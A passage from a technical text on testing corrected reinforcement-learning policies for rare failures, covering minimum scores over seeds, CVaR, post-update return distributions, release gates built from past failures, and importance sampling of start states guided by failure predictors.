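The argument depends on a stable ratio. Let h be the share of episodes that reach a hazardous situation, whether or not it ends badly, and c the share of those that end in failure. The failure rate is then

$$f = h\,c.$$

If a correction doesn't change the share of failures that are catastrophic, the catastrophe rate changes in proportion to the failure rate. But that share may differ between agents. Human drivers report about 174 crashes for every death, and a driverless car may have a different ratio, for example if it avoids minor scrapes more reliably than high-speed collisions.

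A correction can also change c. If the hazardous situation in the running example is the rare state itself, the correction leaves h at 1% but raises c from 5% to 50%, so the failure rate becomes 0.5%. A tester who still assumed one failure per 20 visits would estimate 0.05%, a tenth of the true rate.

The risk is greatest when the correction targets near misses directly. Training a car to keep farther away from parked vehicles will reduce the number of close passes, but it may not help when a child runs out from between them. A tester who relies on near misses therefore has to measure c again after a correction, for example by starting test episodes in the hazardous situation.

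## Minimum scores over seeds

Failure rates, like percentiles and CVaR, describe a single corrected policy. Repeating the correction with another random seed produces a different policy, which may be much better or worse. König and colleagues' 48 corrected CartPole policies, for example, ranged from nearly undamaged to badly damaged.

To test the correction procedure itself, a developer can run it n times with different seeds, score each of the n policies, and report the lowest score:

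$$M_{\min}=\min(M_1,\dots,M_n),$$

where $M_i$ is the score of the policy from run i. The score is usually the mean return, but it can be any metric. For a failure rate, where a high value is bad, the tester reports the highest rate instead.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) compares standard training algorithms with versions that a language model evolved. In one test, LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land softly. The standard algorithm's three training seeds gave mean returns between −31.6 and 180.0, because the spacecraft crashed with one of them. With the evolved algorithm, it landed with all three. According to *RLDISCOVER*, landing with every seed matters more than the change in the mean.

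### Seeds of the correction and seeds of the test

A seed can initialise the correction procedure or the test environment. A new correction seed produces new weights, whereas a new test seed changes only the start state and the environment's noise.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* takes each model's minimum score over test seeds. Eight language models with fixed weights had to download and clean records from a simulated database, and the seed determined the data and the faults. GPT-4o ranked fifth by mean score, but its lowest score in 50 runs was 0. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. A follow-up on one task traced GPT-4o's failures to a page number that was off by one. The model tried a different number in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failed ones. This minimum is the worst episode of a fixed model, so it doesn't show what another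 training run would have produced.

Researchers often change the agent and environment seeds together for each training run, as in the 50 runs in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). This is a reasonable way to predict the result of a new run, but a low score may then come from a bad policy or from difficult episodes. Testing all n policies on the same start states makes the scores easier to compare.

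The minimum over correction seeds is useful if the developer will run the procedure again and can't test every result thoroughly, for instance when each robot in a fleet gets its own correction. If the developer makes ten correction runs and releases only one of the policies, the released policy's own tail is what matters, because the other nine are never used. The developer should also test that policy again on new episodes, because if it had the highest of ten measured scores, some of its lead was probably luck.

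For a correction without a random step, such as Abbas and Seraj's weight edit, the tester has to vary the set of recorded failures instead of the seed.

### How the minimum depends on the number of runs

If the scores of the runs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{\min}]=\mu-e_n\,\sigma,\qquad e_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

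where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table lists $e_n$ together with the probability that n runs include at least one bad one.

| Correction runs n | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | Chance of including a bad run if 1 in 10 is bad | The same if 1 in 20 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 27% | 14% |
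| 5 | 1.16 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 88% | 64% |
| 29 | 2.03 | 95% | 77% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 99% | 92% |

The minimum over seeds, like the single worst episode, can be compared fairly only between procedures with the same number of runs. If two procedures are equally good but one is run with ten seeds and the other with five, the expected minimum is 0.38 standard deviations lower for the one with ten.

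The σ in the formula is the spread between independent runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against confusing it with the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run, or with the error from a short test. Both are easier to measure, but neither predicts how a run with a new seed will perform.

The last two columns of the table don't assume a bell curve, which is a poor model if most runs succeed and a few go badly wrong. They use the same calculation as the smallest useful test of a percentile, with correction runs in place of episodes. If a share $p$ of runs goes wrong, the chance of seeing at least one such run in $n$ seeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a failure that occurs in one run out of ten, five seeds have only about a 41% chance of including it.

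*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes such a case. A DQN agent had to cross a map with puddles, and about 5% of training runs ended with very low scores. Ten runs had about a 60% chance of including none of these, in which case the researcher would overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. In this example, about 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation. But 20 runs still have a 36% chance of including no bad ones, so a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs 59 runs.

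DQN had rare catastrophic runs in nearly every environment tested. In LunarLander, some agents flew away and collected penalties until time ran out. The interquartile mean, a popular remedy for noisy comparisons, drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes the average steadier but removes the catastrophic runs that a safety test should find.

In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), all 50 training seeds succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% for the chance that a new seed succeeds. So the data are compatible with a failure in one run out of 14.

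Most experiments use far fewer seeds. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten after finding that confidence intervals narrowed rapidly up to five seeds and slowly after that. This is a sensible criterion for estimating an average, but ten seeds still have a 35% chance of missing a problem that affects one run in ten. Even for averages, *Position* (2024) concludes that researchers can't trust the usual confidence intervals with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment.

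### Noise from short tests

The measured minimum also depends on how long the developer tests each policy. With N episodes per policy, roughly normal errors, and the earlier standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ (between policies) and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ (within one policy),

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{\min}]\approx\mu-e_n\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{N}}.$$

For example, suppose the true mean returns of five policies have a standard deviation of 1 point. If single returns have a standard deviation of 5 and each test has 25 episodes, the standard error of each measured mean is also 1 point. The expected minimum is then 1.64 points below the mean, compared with 1.16 without measurement error. Even five identical policies would have an expected measured minimum 1.16 points below their common mean, so a low minimum doesn't prove that the seeds differ.

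The remedy is to test the lowest-scoring policy again on new episodes. In this example, on average, half of its shortfall is bad luck, so its second score should be about 0.8 points below the mean. The developer should report the second score as an estimate for that policy, not as the minimum of a full set of runs.

### Risk across runs and across episodes

A classic set of metrics keeps the variation between runs apart from the variation between episodes. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use CVaR for both:

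| Metric | What goes into it | What a bad value means |
|---|---|---|
| Risk across runs | The final performance of each training run | Some seeds produce poor policies |
| Risk across rollouts of a fixed policy | The return of each test run of one trained policy | The policy sometimes performs poorly |

A further pair of metrics tracks drops in performance during training.

Risk across runs is closely related to the minimum over seeds. If the tail level α is at most 1/n, the estimated CVaR is the lowest of the n scores. With 30 runs, the 10% CVaR is the average of the worst three. CVaR's advantage over the minimum is that its target doesn't change as the developer adds runs. But the estimate is still optimistic when there are few runs. For normally distributed scores, the true 20% CVaR is 1.40 standard deviations below the mean, whereas the estimate from five runs is their minimum, which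 is only 1.16 below on average.

Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms with 30 seeds each on simulated robots, then tested every final policy on 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but did relatively poorly on the reliability metrics for fixed policies. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every metric for the training phase. The researchers had only five runs per algorithm for Atari games, so a CVaR across runs at any level up to 20% is just the worst run.

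*A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025) applied the same metrics to a four-legged robot. PPO was more stable during training, but SAC produced more consistent gaits when deployed. A developer who looked only at the training metrics would have picked the less consistent policy.

### When every run has the same damage

Chan and colleagues define a policy's performance as its mean or median reward. Their measure of risk across runs is therefore the CVaR of these averages, which already hide rare bad episodes. The minimum over seeds of the mean return hides them for the same reason.

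Imagine five correction runs that all do the damage from the running example and differ only slightly in ordinary episodes:

| Correction run | Mean return without a failure | Failure rate | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.8 | 0.5% | 100.30 |
| 2 | 100.9 | 0.5% | 100.40 |
| 3 | 101.0 | 0.5% | 100.50 |
| 4 | 101.1 | 0.5% | 100.59 |
| 5 | 101.2 | 0.5% | 100.69 |

The lowest mean return among the five runs is 100.30, which is higher than the old policy's 99.95, even though all five fail ten times as often as the old policy. Taking the minimum over more seeds wouldn't help, because the failure rate rises whatever the seed.

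The minimum over seeds of the mean return is good for detecting a run that collapsed, like the crashed LunarLander agent, but not for detecting rare failures that all the runs share. Shared failures are quite likely after a correction, because if the data contain no examples of the rare state, every seed trains without them.

The same applies to average cost. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes stays below 25. Ten policies from ten seeds could all pass even if each had a rare episode with a very high cost.

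### The minimum of a tail metric

The solution is to compute a tail metric for each policy and then take the worst value over the seeds. The next table compares two possible outcomes of five correction runs. In the first, all five policies have the damage from the running example. In the second, only one policy does, and the other four have the higher ordinary return and the old failure rate. All values are exact, without test error.

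| | Old policy | All five runs damaged | One run in five damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mean return | 99.95 | 100.50 | 100.50 |
| Average 5% CVaR | 88.8 | 81.4 | 88.1 |
| Minimum 5% CVaR | 88.8 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Average failure rate | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| Highest failure rate | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The minimum mean return rises in both cases. The average CVaR shows the damage clearly if all the runs share it, but drops by only 0.7 points if one run has it. The minimum CVaR and the highest failure rate show the damage in both cases, but they don't distinguish one bad run from five, so the developer should also publish each run's scores.

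This combination takes a lot of computation because the developer needs enough runs to include a bad one and enough episodes to recognise it. Suppose one correction run in ten produces the damaged policy. The developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one damaged policy, and then has to tell a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 0.05%.

A single failure is no longer suspicious, because an undamaged policy has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 600 episodes, and among 29 such policies some failures are almost certain. One workable rule is to test each policy on 2,100 episodes and flag any with six or more failures. A damaged policy has about a 95% chance of reaching six failures. If all 29 policies are undamaged, the chance that any of them reaches six is about 2%. Overall, the test has about a 94% chance of detecting the problem.

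That comes to 29 correction runs and 60,900 episodes. A simulator that runs 100 episodes per second finishes them in about ten minutes, so the 29 corrections take most of the time. A physical robot with two-minute episodes would have to run continuously for 12 weeks. If the developer only wants to rule out damage that all the runs share, one corrected policy and 2,100 episodes are enough.

The minimum CVaR over seeds needs a similar margin for error. With 1,000 episodes, the estimated 5% CVaR of an undamaged policy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The lowest of ten such estimates would be about two points too low on average, even if all ten policies were identical.

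### What one more update can do

Repeating a whole correction 29 times often takes too much compute. A smaller experiment is to make many copies of one policy, apply a single training update to each copy using a different random batch of training data, and test each result. The returns of the updated policies form the *post-update return distribution*.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, introduced this measurement. If θ stands for the policy's weights, u for the update rule and X for the random batch, the post-update return is

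$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=R\big(u(\theta,X)\big),$$

where R is the return from one fixed start state. The policies and the simulated robots contained no randomness, so all the variation came from the updates. To measure the lower tail, they used the *left-tail probability*, the share of updates after which the return is less than half of its most common value. If most updates lead to a return near 4,000, it counts the returns below 2,000.

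They measured this for 600 policies, taken from ten points in each of 20 training runs for each of three algorithms, and applied 1,000 separate updates to each policy. Policies with similar mean returns had very different lower tails. For some, roughly 10% of single updates led to a poor return. Differences in gait can lie behind this. One policy for a one-legged hopping robot hopped upright and stayed stable after almost every update, while another had a curved, sometimes faster gait and often fell.

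The bad returns came from sudden missteps. A failing policy typically collected reward at the same rate as a successful one until it fell or got stuck. The failures in the running example are similar, in that the agent performs normally until it reaches a particular state.

Imitating a policy doesn't reliably preserve its stability. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy existing policies and compared each copy with its original. For a two-legged walking robot, the correlation between originals and copies was 0.97 for mean return but only 0.22 for left-tail probability. For the HalfCheetah robot, both correlations were about 0.98 or higher. A correction that works by imitation could therefore preserve the mean return but leave a policy that the next update is more likely to break.

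A post-update distribution differs from a distribution over correction runs because a correction usually consists of many updates, and later ones may repair or add to the damage from earlier ones. The result also depends on the chosen threshold. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports a related measure, how far random changes can move a policy's weights before half of 64 altered copies fail the task. For one evolutionary method, this distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times PPO's, depending on the definition of failure and the share of failed copies.

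### Rejecting or preventing risky updates

Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, had already observed that a nearly optimal policy can become arbitrarily bad one step later. They tested the new policy against the old one, usually on ten episodes each, and switched only if a statistical test favoured the new policy's mean return. This made training more stable, but it would protect little against the damage in the running example, because the corrected policy has a 95% chance of completing ten episodes without a failure.

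Rahn and colleagues based the decision on the lower tail of the post-update distribution instead:

1. Apply many separate updates to the current policy and calculate the CVaR of the resulting returns.
2. Make one proposed update, and calculate the same CVaR for the new policy.
3. Keep the new policy if its CVaR is at least (1 − δ) times the old one, where δ is a small tolerance. Otherwise go back to the old weights.

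The paper uses CVaR because a policy that always performs badly has a low left-tail probability, since its performance can't fall much further. After 40 training steps, its method had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary training, but every proposed update requires many extra policy tests.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to get the same benefit without those tests. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and reinforces actions that turn out better than predicted. Jabs and colleagues replaced the critic's single prediction with a distribution. They reduced the credit for actions in states where that distribution was lopsided (high skewness) or had heavy tails (high kurtosis). They trained five versions of PPO on four simulated robots with ten seeds, and each run lasted 60 million steps. The table gives the standard deviation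 of the post-update returns, averaged over the seeds.

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 106 | 265 | 234 | 799 |
| PPO with Rahn and colleagues' rejection rule | 89 | 370 | 207 | 643 |
| PPO with a predicted distribution, no penalty | 94 | 313 | 234 | 1,246 |
| The same with a kurtosis penalty | 77 | 413 | 58 | 196 |
| The same with a skewness penalty | 98 | 288 | 142 | 227 |

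The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by 75% for Walker2D, while returns stayed competitive. For HalfCheetah, the kurtosis penalty widened the spread by 56% and the skewness penalty widened it by 9%. Standard PPO had the narrowest spread for HalfCheetah.

Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalties help only where the critic tracks the effects of updates poorly. The correlation between the critic's predictions and the actual returns after an update was 0.74 for HalfCheetah and between 0.20 and 0.50 for the other three robots. These correlations fit the results, but four robots are a small sample, and HalfCheetah is also the only one whose episodes don't end when it falls.

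A narrower spread doesn't necessarily mean a safer lower tail. If every update moves the return up or down by 100 points, the standard deviation of the changes is 100. If one update in a hundred lowers the return by 1,000 points and the others change nothing, the standard deviation is also about 100.

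## Choosing where test episodes start

In the running example, 99 out of 100 test episodes never reach the rare state, so they contain no information about the damage there. A tester with a simulator can start episodes in that state and see failures almost at once. The tester then has to convert the results into the agent's failure rate under its normal start distribution.

### Reaching a dangerous state and failing in it

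If an agent fails only in certain dangerous states, its failure rate is a product of two probabilities:

$$f = P(\text{reach a dangerous state})\times P(\text{fail}\mid\text{reach it}).$$

The second factor is the conditional failure rate, which the correction in the running example raised from 5% to 50%. With many kinds of dangerous situation, f is a sum of such products. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) writes the crash rate of a driverless car as

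$$P(A)=\sum_x P(A|x)\,p(x),$$

where p(x) is the frequency of scenario x in normal traffic and P(A|x) is the probability of a crash in it.

Starting every episode in the rare state sets the first factor to 1. This table gives how many episodes a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| | Old policy | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starts | 5,990 | 598 |
| Starts in the rare state | 59 | 5 |

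Ten episodes started in the rare state are enough to distinguish the two policies. If testers reject any policy that fails in three or more of them, they will reject the corrected policy with 95% probability and the old one with 1%. With ordinary starts, a test with about the same error rates takes 1,550 episodes.

The start states have to resemble those in which the agent enters the dangerous region during ordinary episodes. If a car usually enters an icy bend at 60 kilometres per hour, a test that starts it there at a standstill measures a different conditional failure rate. One solution is to run ordinary episodes, save the simulator's state whenever the agent enters the region, and start the tests from the saved states. After a correction, the tester should save new states, because the corrected policy may enter the region faster or from another side.

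### How often the agent gets there

A correction can also change how likely the agent is to enter the dangerous region, and tests that start inside that region can't detect this change. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates a driverless car's ability to handle a dangerous situation, such as another car cutting in, from its ability to avoid getting into one, for example by not staying in another car's blind spot.

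A tester who wants the overall failure rate therefore also needs to run some ordinary episodes and count how many reach the dangerous region. How much this two-part test saves depends on the policy. Suppose the tester wants a standard error of one-fifth of the failure rate and divides the episodes optimally between the two parts.

| | Ordinary episodes only | Two-part test |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 50,000 | 5,100 |
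| Corrected policy | 5,000 | 3,000 |

The saving is tenfold for the old policy but less than half for the corrected one. The corrected agent fails in half of its visits to the rare state, so visits are only twice as common as failures and nearly as hard to count. Starting in the rare state therefore works very well for checking whether the agent has lost a skill, but much less well for measuring its overall failure rate.

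The other limitation is that someone has to know which states are dangerous. Developers can take them from incident reports, from experts, or, if a formal verifier can handle the policy, from its counterexamples. All of these sources can miss dangerous states. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand, so a list of unusual hazards would have missed most of them.

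### Suites of past failures

The most obvious dangerous states to test are those in which earlier versions of the policy failed. Developers can turn a list of these states into a release gate, a test that every updated policy has to pass before it goes into use.

*Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes such a gate for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The policy decides which app answers a user's request, and it updates itself regularly from logged conversations. When someone reports a defect, engineers first write a rule that takes the affected requests away from the policy. They also store a few examples, some recording the wrong action and others the action the user wanted. The suite had about 50 examples from 10 to 15 defects.

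After each update, the gate works as follows:

1. Run the new policy on every stored example and note its most likely action.
2. Count an example as failed if the policy repeats a recorded wrong action or doesn't choose a recorded right one.
3. For each failed example, calculate the certainty C of the failure and the probability E that the policy, and not a handwritten rule, would handle the request.
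4. Block the release if C + E − 1 is above a threshold.

C and E roughly correspond to the two factors of the failure rate, in reverse order. The formula gives the lowest possible probability that both events happen. If a policy fails an example with 99% certainty but would handle the request only 5% of the time, the result is 0.04, which is below a moderate threshold, so the gate doesn't block it. Ahuja and colleagues chose this lenient version to avoid unnecessary blocks, and it can be very lenient. With C at 60% and E at 40%, the formula gives 0 and the gate skips the example, although the probability would be 24% if the two were independent.

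Ahuja and colleagues also trained the policy on two-thirds of the examples. This fixed an average of 70% of the failures among them, and they report that the policy could also take over the whole held-out third. But each defect had examples in both groups, so the held-out examples tested whether a fix carried over to similar requests. They contained no information about defects that nobody had reported yet.

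Testing an agent only from starts where it once failed can miss a weakness, because the agent can learn to cope with those particular starts and keep the underlying problem. In humanoid experiments from 2018, Uesato and colleagues restarted trained agents from every pose that had caused a fall during training, most recent first. In the median case, this produced a fall after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random poses. For one of the five agents, however, none of the old poses caused a fall, although the agent still fell from other poses. In a driving simulator, none of the usable old starts caused a crash for any agent.

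A test suite should also repeat each test if outcomes are partly random. The corrected policy in the running example passes a single test in the rare state half the time, but passes five in a row only 3% of the time.

Tests of self-driving cars often use a fixed list of scenarios in a similar way, though the scenarios need not be past failures. Liu and colleagues' framework includes such a test, modelled on the human driving exam. It covers basic skills, such as following another car or reacting to one that cuts in, each at several levels of risk. A second test puts the car in simulated natural traffic to look for unanticipated failures and measure the crash rate. The fixed list can't give a reliable crash rate because, as *TeraSim* (2025) points out, predefined scenarios don't occur with the same frequency in the test as on the road.

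### Importance sampling

The tester can correct for unnatural frequencies of start states if they know what those frequencies are. Importance sampling draws start states from a distribution, called the *proposal*, in which dangerous states are more common than they naturally are, and then weights each result to correct for the difference.

Let P(x) be the normal probability of start state x and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let φ(x) be the probability that an episode starting at x ends in failure. The weight of a start is

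$$w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

so a start that the tester draws 50 times as often as normal counts for one-fiftieth. The estimated failure rate from N episodes is

$$\hat f=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, because the proposal's probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[w(x)\,C]=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\varphi(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,\varphi(x)=f.$$

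This requires Q(x) to be above zero for every start from which the agent can fail.

Suppose the start state in the running example determines whether an episode reaches the rare state, and 1% of starts lead there. The tester draws half of the test starts from this 1%. Each start from the 1% has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With 100 episodes, the corrected policy fails about 25 times, so the estimate is 25 × 0.02/100 = 0.5%. The standard error is about 0.09 percentage points. A test with ordinary starts would need around 6,600 episodes to be as precise.

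Importance sampling also accounts for how often the agent reaches dangerous states, because φ(x) is the probability of failing at any point in an episode from start x. If a correction makes the agent reach those states more often from the same starts, φ(x) and the estimate both increase.

Which proposal is best? The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)=\frac1N\left(\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2\,\varphi(x)}{Q(x)}-f^2\right),$$

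and only the sum depends on Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big(\sum_x P(x)\sqrt{\varphi(x)}\Big)^2=\Big(\sum_x \frac{P(x)\sqrt{\varphi(x)}}{\sqrt{Q(x)}}\,\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2\le\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2\,\varphi(x)}{Q(x)}\cdot\sum_x Q(x).$$

The last factor is 1, so the left-hand side is a lower limit that no proposal can beat. A proposal reaches it when

$$Q(x)\propto P(x)\sqrt{\varphi(x)}.$$

If one of two equally common starts is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, the tester should draw it ten times as often. The square root appears because the outcome of an episode is partly random. If the start state fully determined the outcome, φ(x) would always be 0 or 1, and the best proposal would include only starts that lead to failure. Every weight would then equal f, and the estimate would have no error.

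The tester doesn't know φ(x) for every start, so in practice the proposal uses a guess. A bad guess leaves the estimate unbiased as long as Q(x) is above zero for every start that contributes to the quantity being estimated, but it can make the variance very large.

### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

Estimating φ for a reliable agent is difficult because there are hardly any failures to learn from. If Uesato and colleagues had tested their median humanoid agent for as long as they trained it, an ordinary classifier would have had only two or three falls as examples.

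They solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. Using recorded training episodes, except those from the very beginning, when the agent failed most, they trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure. The network's inputs were the start state, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure had added to the agent's actions. For the final agent, the tester sets the progress to its last value and the noise to zero.

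Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, so the proposal stays the same if the predictor overestimates every failure probability tenfold. Data from weaker agents can therefore be useful even though these agents fail far too often, provided they fail from the same kinds of starts.

Uesato and colleagues first used the predictor to search for a single failure. They drew thousands of start states from the usual distribution, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They compared this search with random starts on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall. The table shows the average number of episodes until a failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

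| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Guided search | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

On the humanoid, random testing would take about 77 hours to produce one fall. Guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

They also estimated failure rates by importance sampling. They drew each start from the usual distribution of starts and accepted it with probability $\sqrt{\hat\varphi(x)}$, where $\hat\varphi$ is the predicted failure probability. If the predictor were exact, the accepted starts would follow the best proposal distribution. On the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability, while random testing needed 510,000. On the car, the numbers were 750 and 11,000.

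These savings are 34-fold and about 14-fold, much less than the 3,100-fold median speed-up in finding one humanoid fall. A search can stop at the first weakness it finds, but a rate estimate has to sample all the important ones, because starts whose risk the predictor underrates have large weights and make the estimate erratic.

The guided estimate was also better at choosing among policies. In a comparison of 50 humanoid versions from different points in training, random testing left 36 tied without a fall after 500,000 episodes in total. The guided estimate led to a version that was more than three times as reliable, which was checked by running 160,000 episodes with each version. Reliability rose and fell during training, although mean return usually climbs fairly steadily, and the final version wasn't the most reliable.

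### When the corrected policy fails in a new way

The method assumes that the tested agent fails in much the same situations as weaker, related agents. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and say the approach is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. The assumption was reasonable for their agents, which were successive versions from a single training run. It is much more doubtful for a corrected policy, because the tester is looking for failures that the old policy didn't have.

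In a variant of the running example, 1% of starts again lead to a known dangerous state in which the old policy fails 5% of the time, for an overall failure rate of 0.05%. A correction leaves this weakness unchanged but makes the agent fail every time from a different 0.5% of starts, which raises the true failure rate to 0.55%. The tester's predictor comes from the old policy, so the proposal draws 90% of starts from the known dangerous group and the other 10% from the normal distribution.

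In a test of 1,000 episodes, there is a 61% chance that no start comes from the new group. The test then contains about 45 failures, all from the known group, and gives an estimate of 0.05%, only a tenth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of less than 0.01 percentage points. In the other 39% of tests, at least one failure from the new group appears with a weight of 10, which raises the estimate to 1.05% or more. The estimator is unbiased, so the estimates average out to the correct value over many tests, but that doesn't help a tester who runs only one. A thousand ordinary episodes would typically have contained five or six failures, and at least one with 99.6% probability.

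The results themselves give no warning. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)=\frac{f^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here r is the share of test episodes that fail under the proposal. The first part is large if failures remain scarce. In the second, χ² measures how far the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in normal use. In the example, the first part is about 21 and the second about 1,630. But if the test contains no failure from the new group, all the observed failures have the same weight, so the tester measures the second part as zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that testers can't use the weights in a test to certify that it covered failures they didn't observe.

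Research on driving tests ran into the same problem. Those tests usually rely on a stand-in, such as a model of a human driver, to predict which situations will be dangerous for the car. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that differences between the stand-in and the real car can make the chosen scenarios suboptimal. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) warns of "catastrophic failures" when a proposal doesn't suit the car under test. It addresses this by combining several stand-ins and adjusting their weights for each car.

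Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested directly how well knowledge about old failures carries over to a new version. They trained an adversary to make a system fail. In one of their problems, a car with a blind spot approached a crossing, and the adversary controlled the pedestrian. The researchers then changed the car and trained the adversary again, either from scratch or with help from earlier versions. They distinguished two kinds of change:

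- The system improves. The blind spot kept its direction and narrowed from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions, so later failures were mostly a subset of earlier ones.
- The system stays about equally good but fails differently. The blind spot pointed in another direction each time.

They also tested both kinds of change in a small grid world. In all four problems, the old adversary gave the new one a head start. But when they fine-tuned only the old adversary's last layer, the result ended up worse than an adversary trained from scratch in three problems. A more flexible method, which learned where each old adversary was useful and trained a new one alongside, did better. For the improving car, it sometimes cut the number of training steps more than tenfold. In the grid world with different failures, the basic version of this method took longer than training from scratch, and the method needed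 an extra step that translated old situations into new ones.

A successful correction resembles the first kind of change, and one that replaces an old failure with a new one resembles the second. The tester doesn't know in advance which has happened, so old failure data are useful for checking whether the known weaknesses are gone but are weak evidence that there are no others.

### Keeping some ordinary episodes

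Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing in parallel with the guided test as a safeguard. If the random test finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise uses the guided one. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

In the example above, with 1,000 episodes for each test, the random half contains three or more failures in 91% of cases, so it usually exposes the new weakness. It works less well when the new failures are rarer. Suppose the new group makes up only 0.05% of starts, so that the correction doubles the failure rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. The random half then contains fewer than three failures 92% of the time, and the tester falls back on the guided estimate, which will most likely still be about 0.05%. The safeguard limits how much a bad predictor can worsen the test, but it can't find new failures too rare for random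 testing.

The tester can also mix the two kinds of start within one proposal:

$$Q(x)=(1-\lambda)\,Q_{\text{guided}}(x)+\lambda\,P(x).$$

Q(x) is then at least λP(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of random testing. With λ = 0.5, the guided test again needs at most about twice as many episodes as random testing. With λ = 0.1, it can need up to ten times as many, and in the example it needed about nine times as many. Using λ = 0.5 in the example would have reduced the chance of missing the new group from 61% to 8%.

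This mixture is common in recent work. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses it to certify that a system rarely fails from a given set of start states. An adaptive model first searches the set for a region where failures are likely, and the proposal then combines this region with the normal distribution. For driving, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) rates each manoeuvre of the surrounding cars by its frequency times its probability of causing a crash. A parameter in the proposal reserves some probability for other manoeuvres in case the ratings are wrong.

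After a correction, λ = 0.5 is a sensible default. At worst it doubles the number of episodes, and it leaves the tester with a large sample of ordinary starts. A small λ is efficient if the old failure data are still relevant, but the tester has reason to doubt that they are.

### Learning from the corrected policy itself

The more thorough solution is to learn where the corrected policy fails instead of relying on its predecessors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models on tests that they almost always pass. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws test questions, shifts the sampling distribution towards those the model got wrong, and repeats. The method needs some failures to begin with, and Uesato and colleagues rejected it for their humanoid because the agent fell too rarely. A damaged policy may be easier to test this way, at least if the new failures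 are common enough to appear in the first round.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, apply importance sampling to repeated corrections of robot policies. They train a small network on the current policy's runs to predict failures, and use it to collect new training data where the risk is high. They then fine-tune the policy on these data and let the resulting "specialist" act only where the predicted risk is above a threshold, while the old policy acts everywhere else. In the experiments with several rounds of correction, they collect new runs after each round to give the predictor fresh data.

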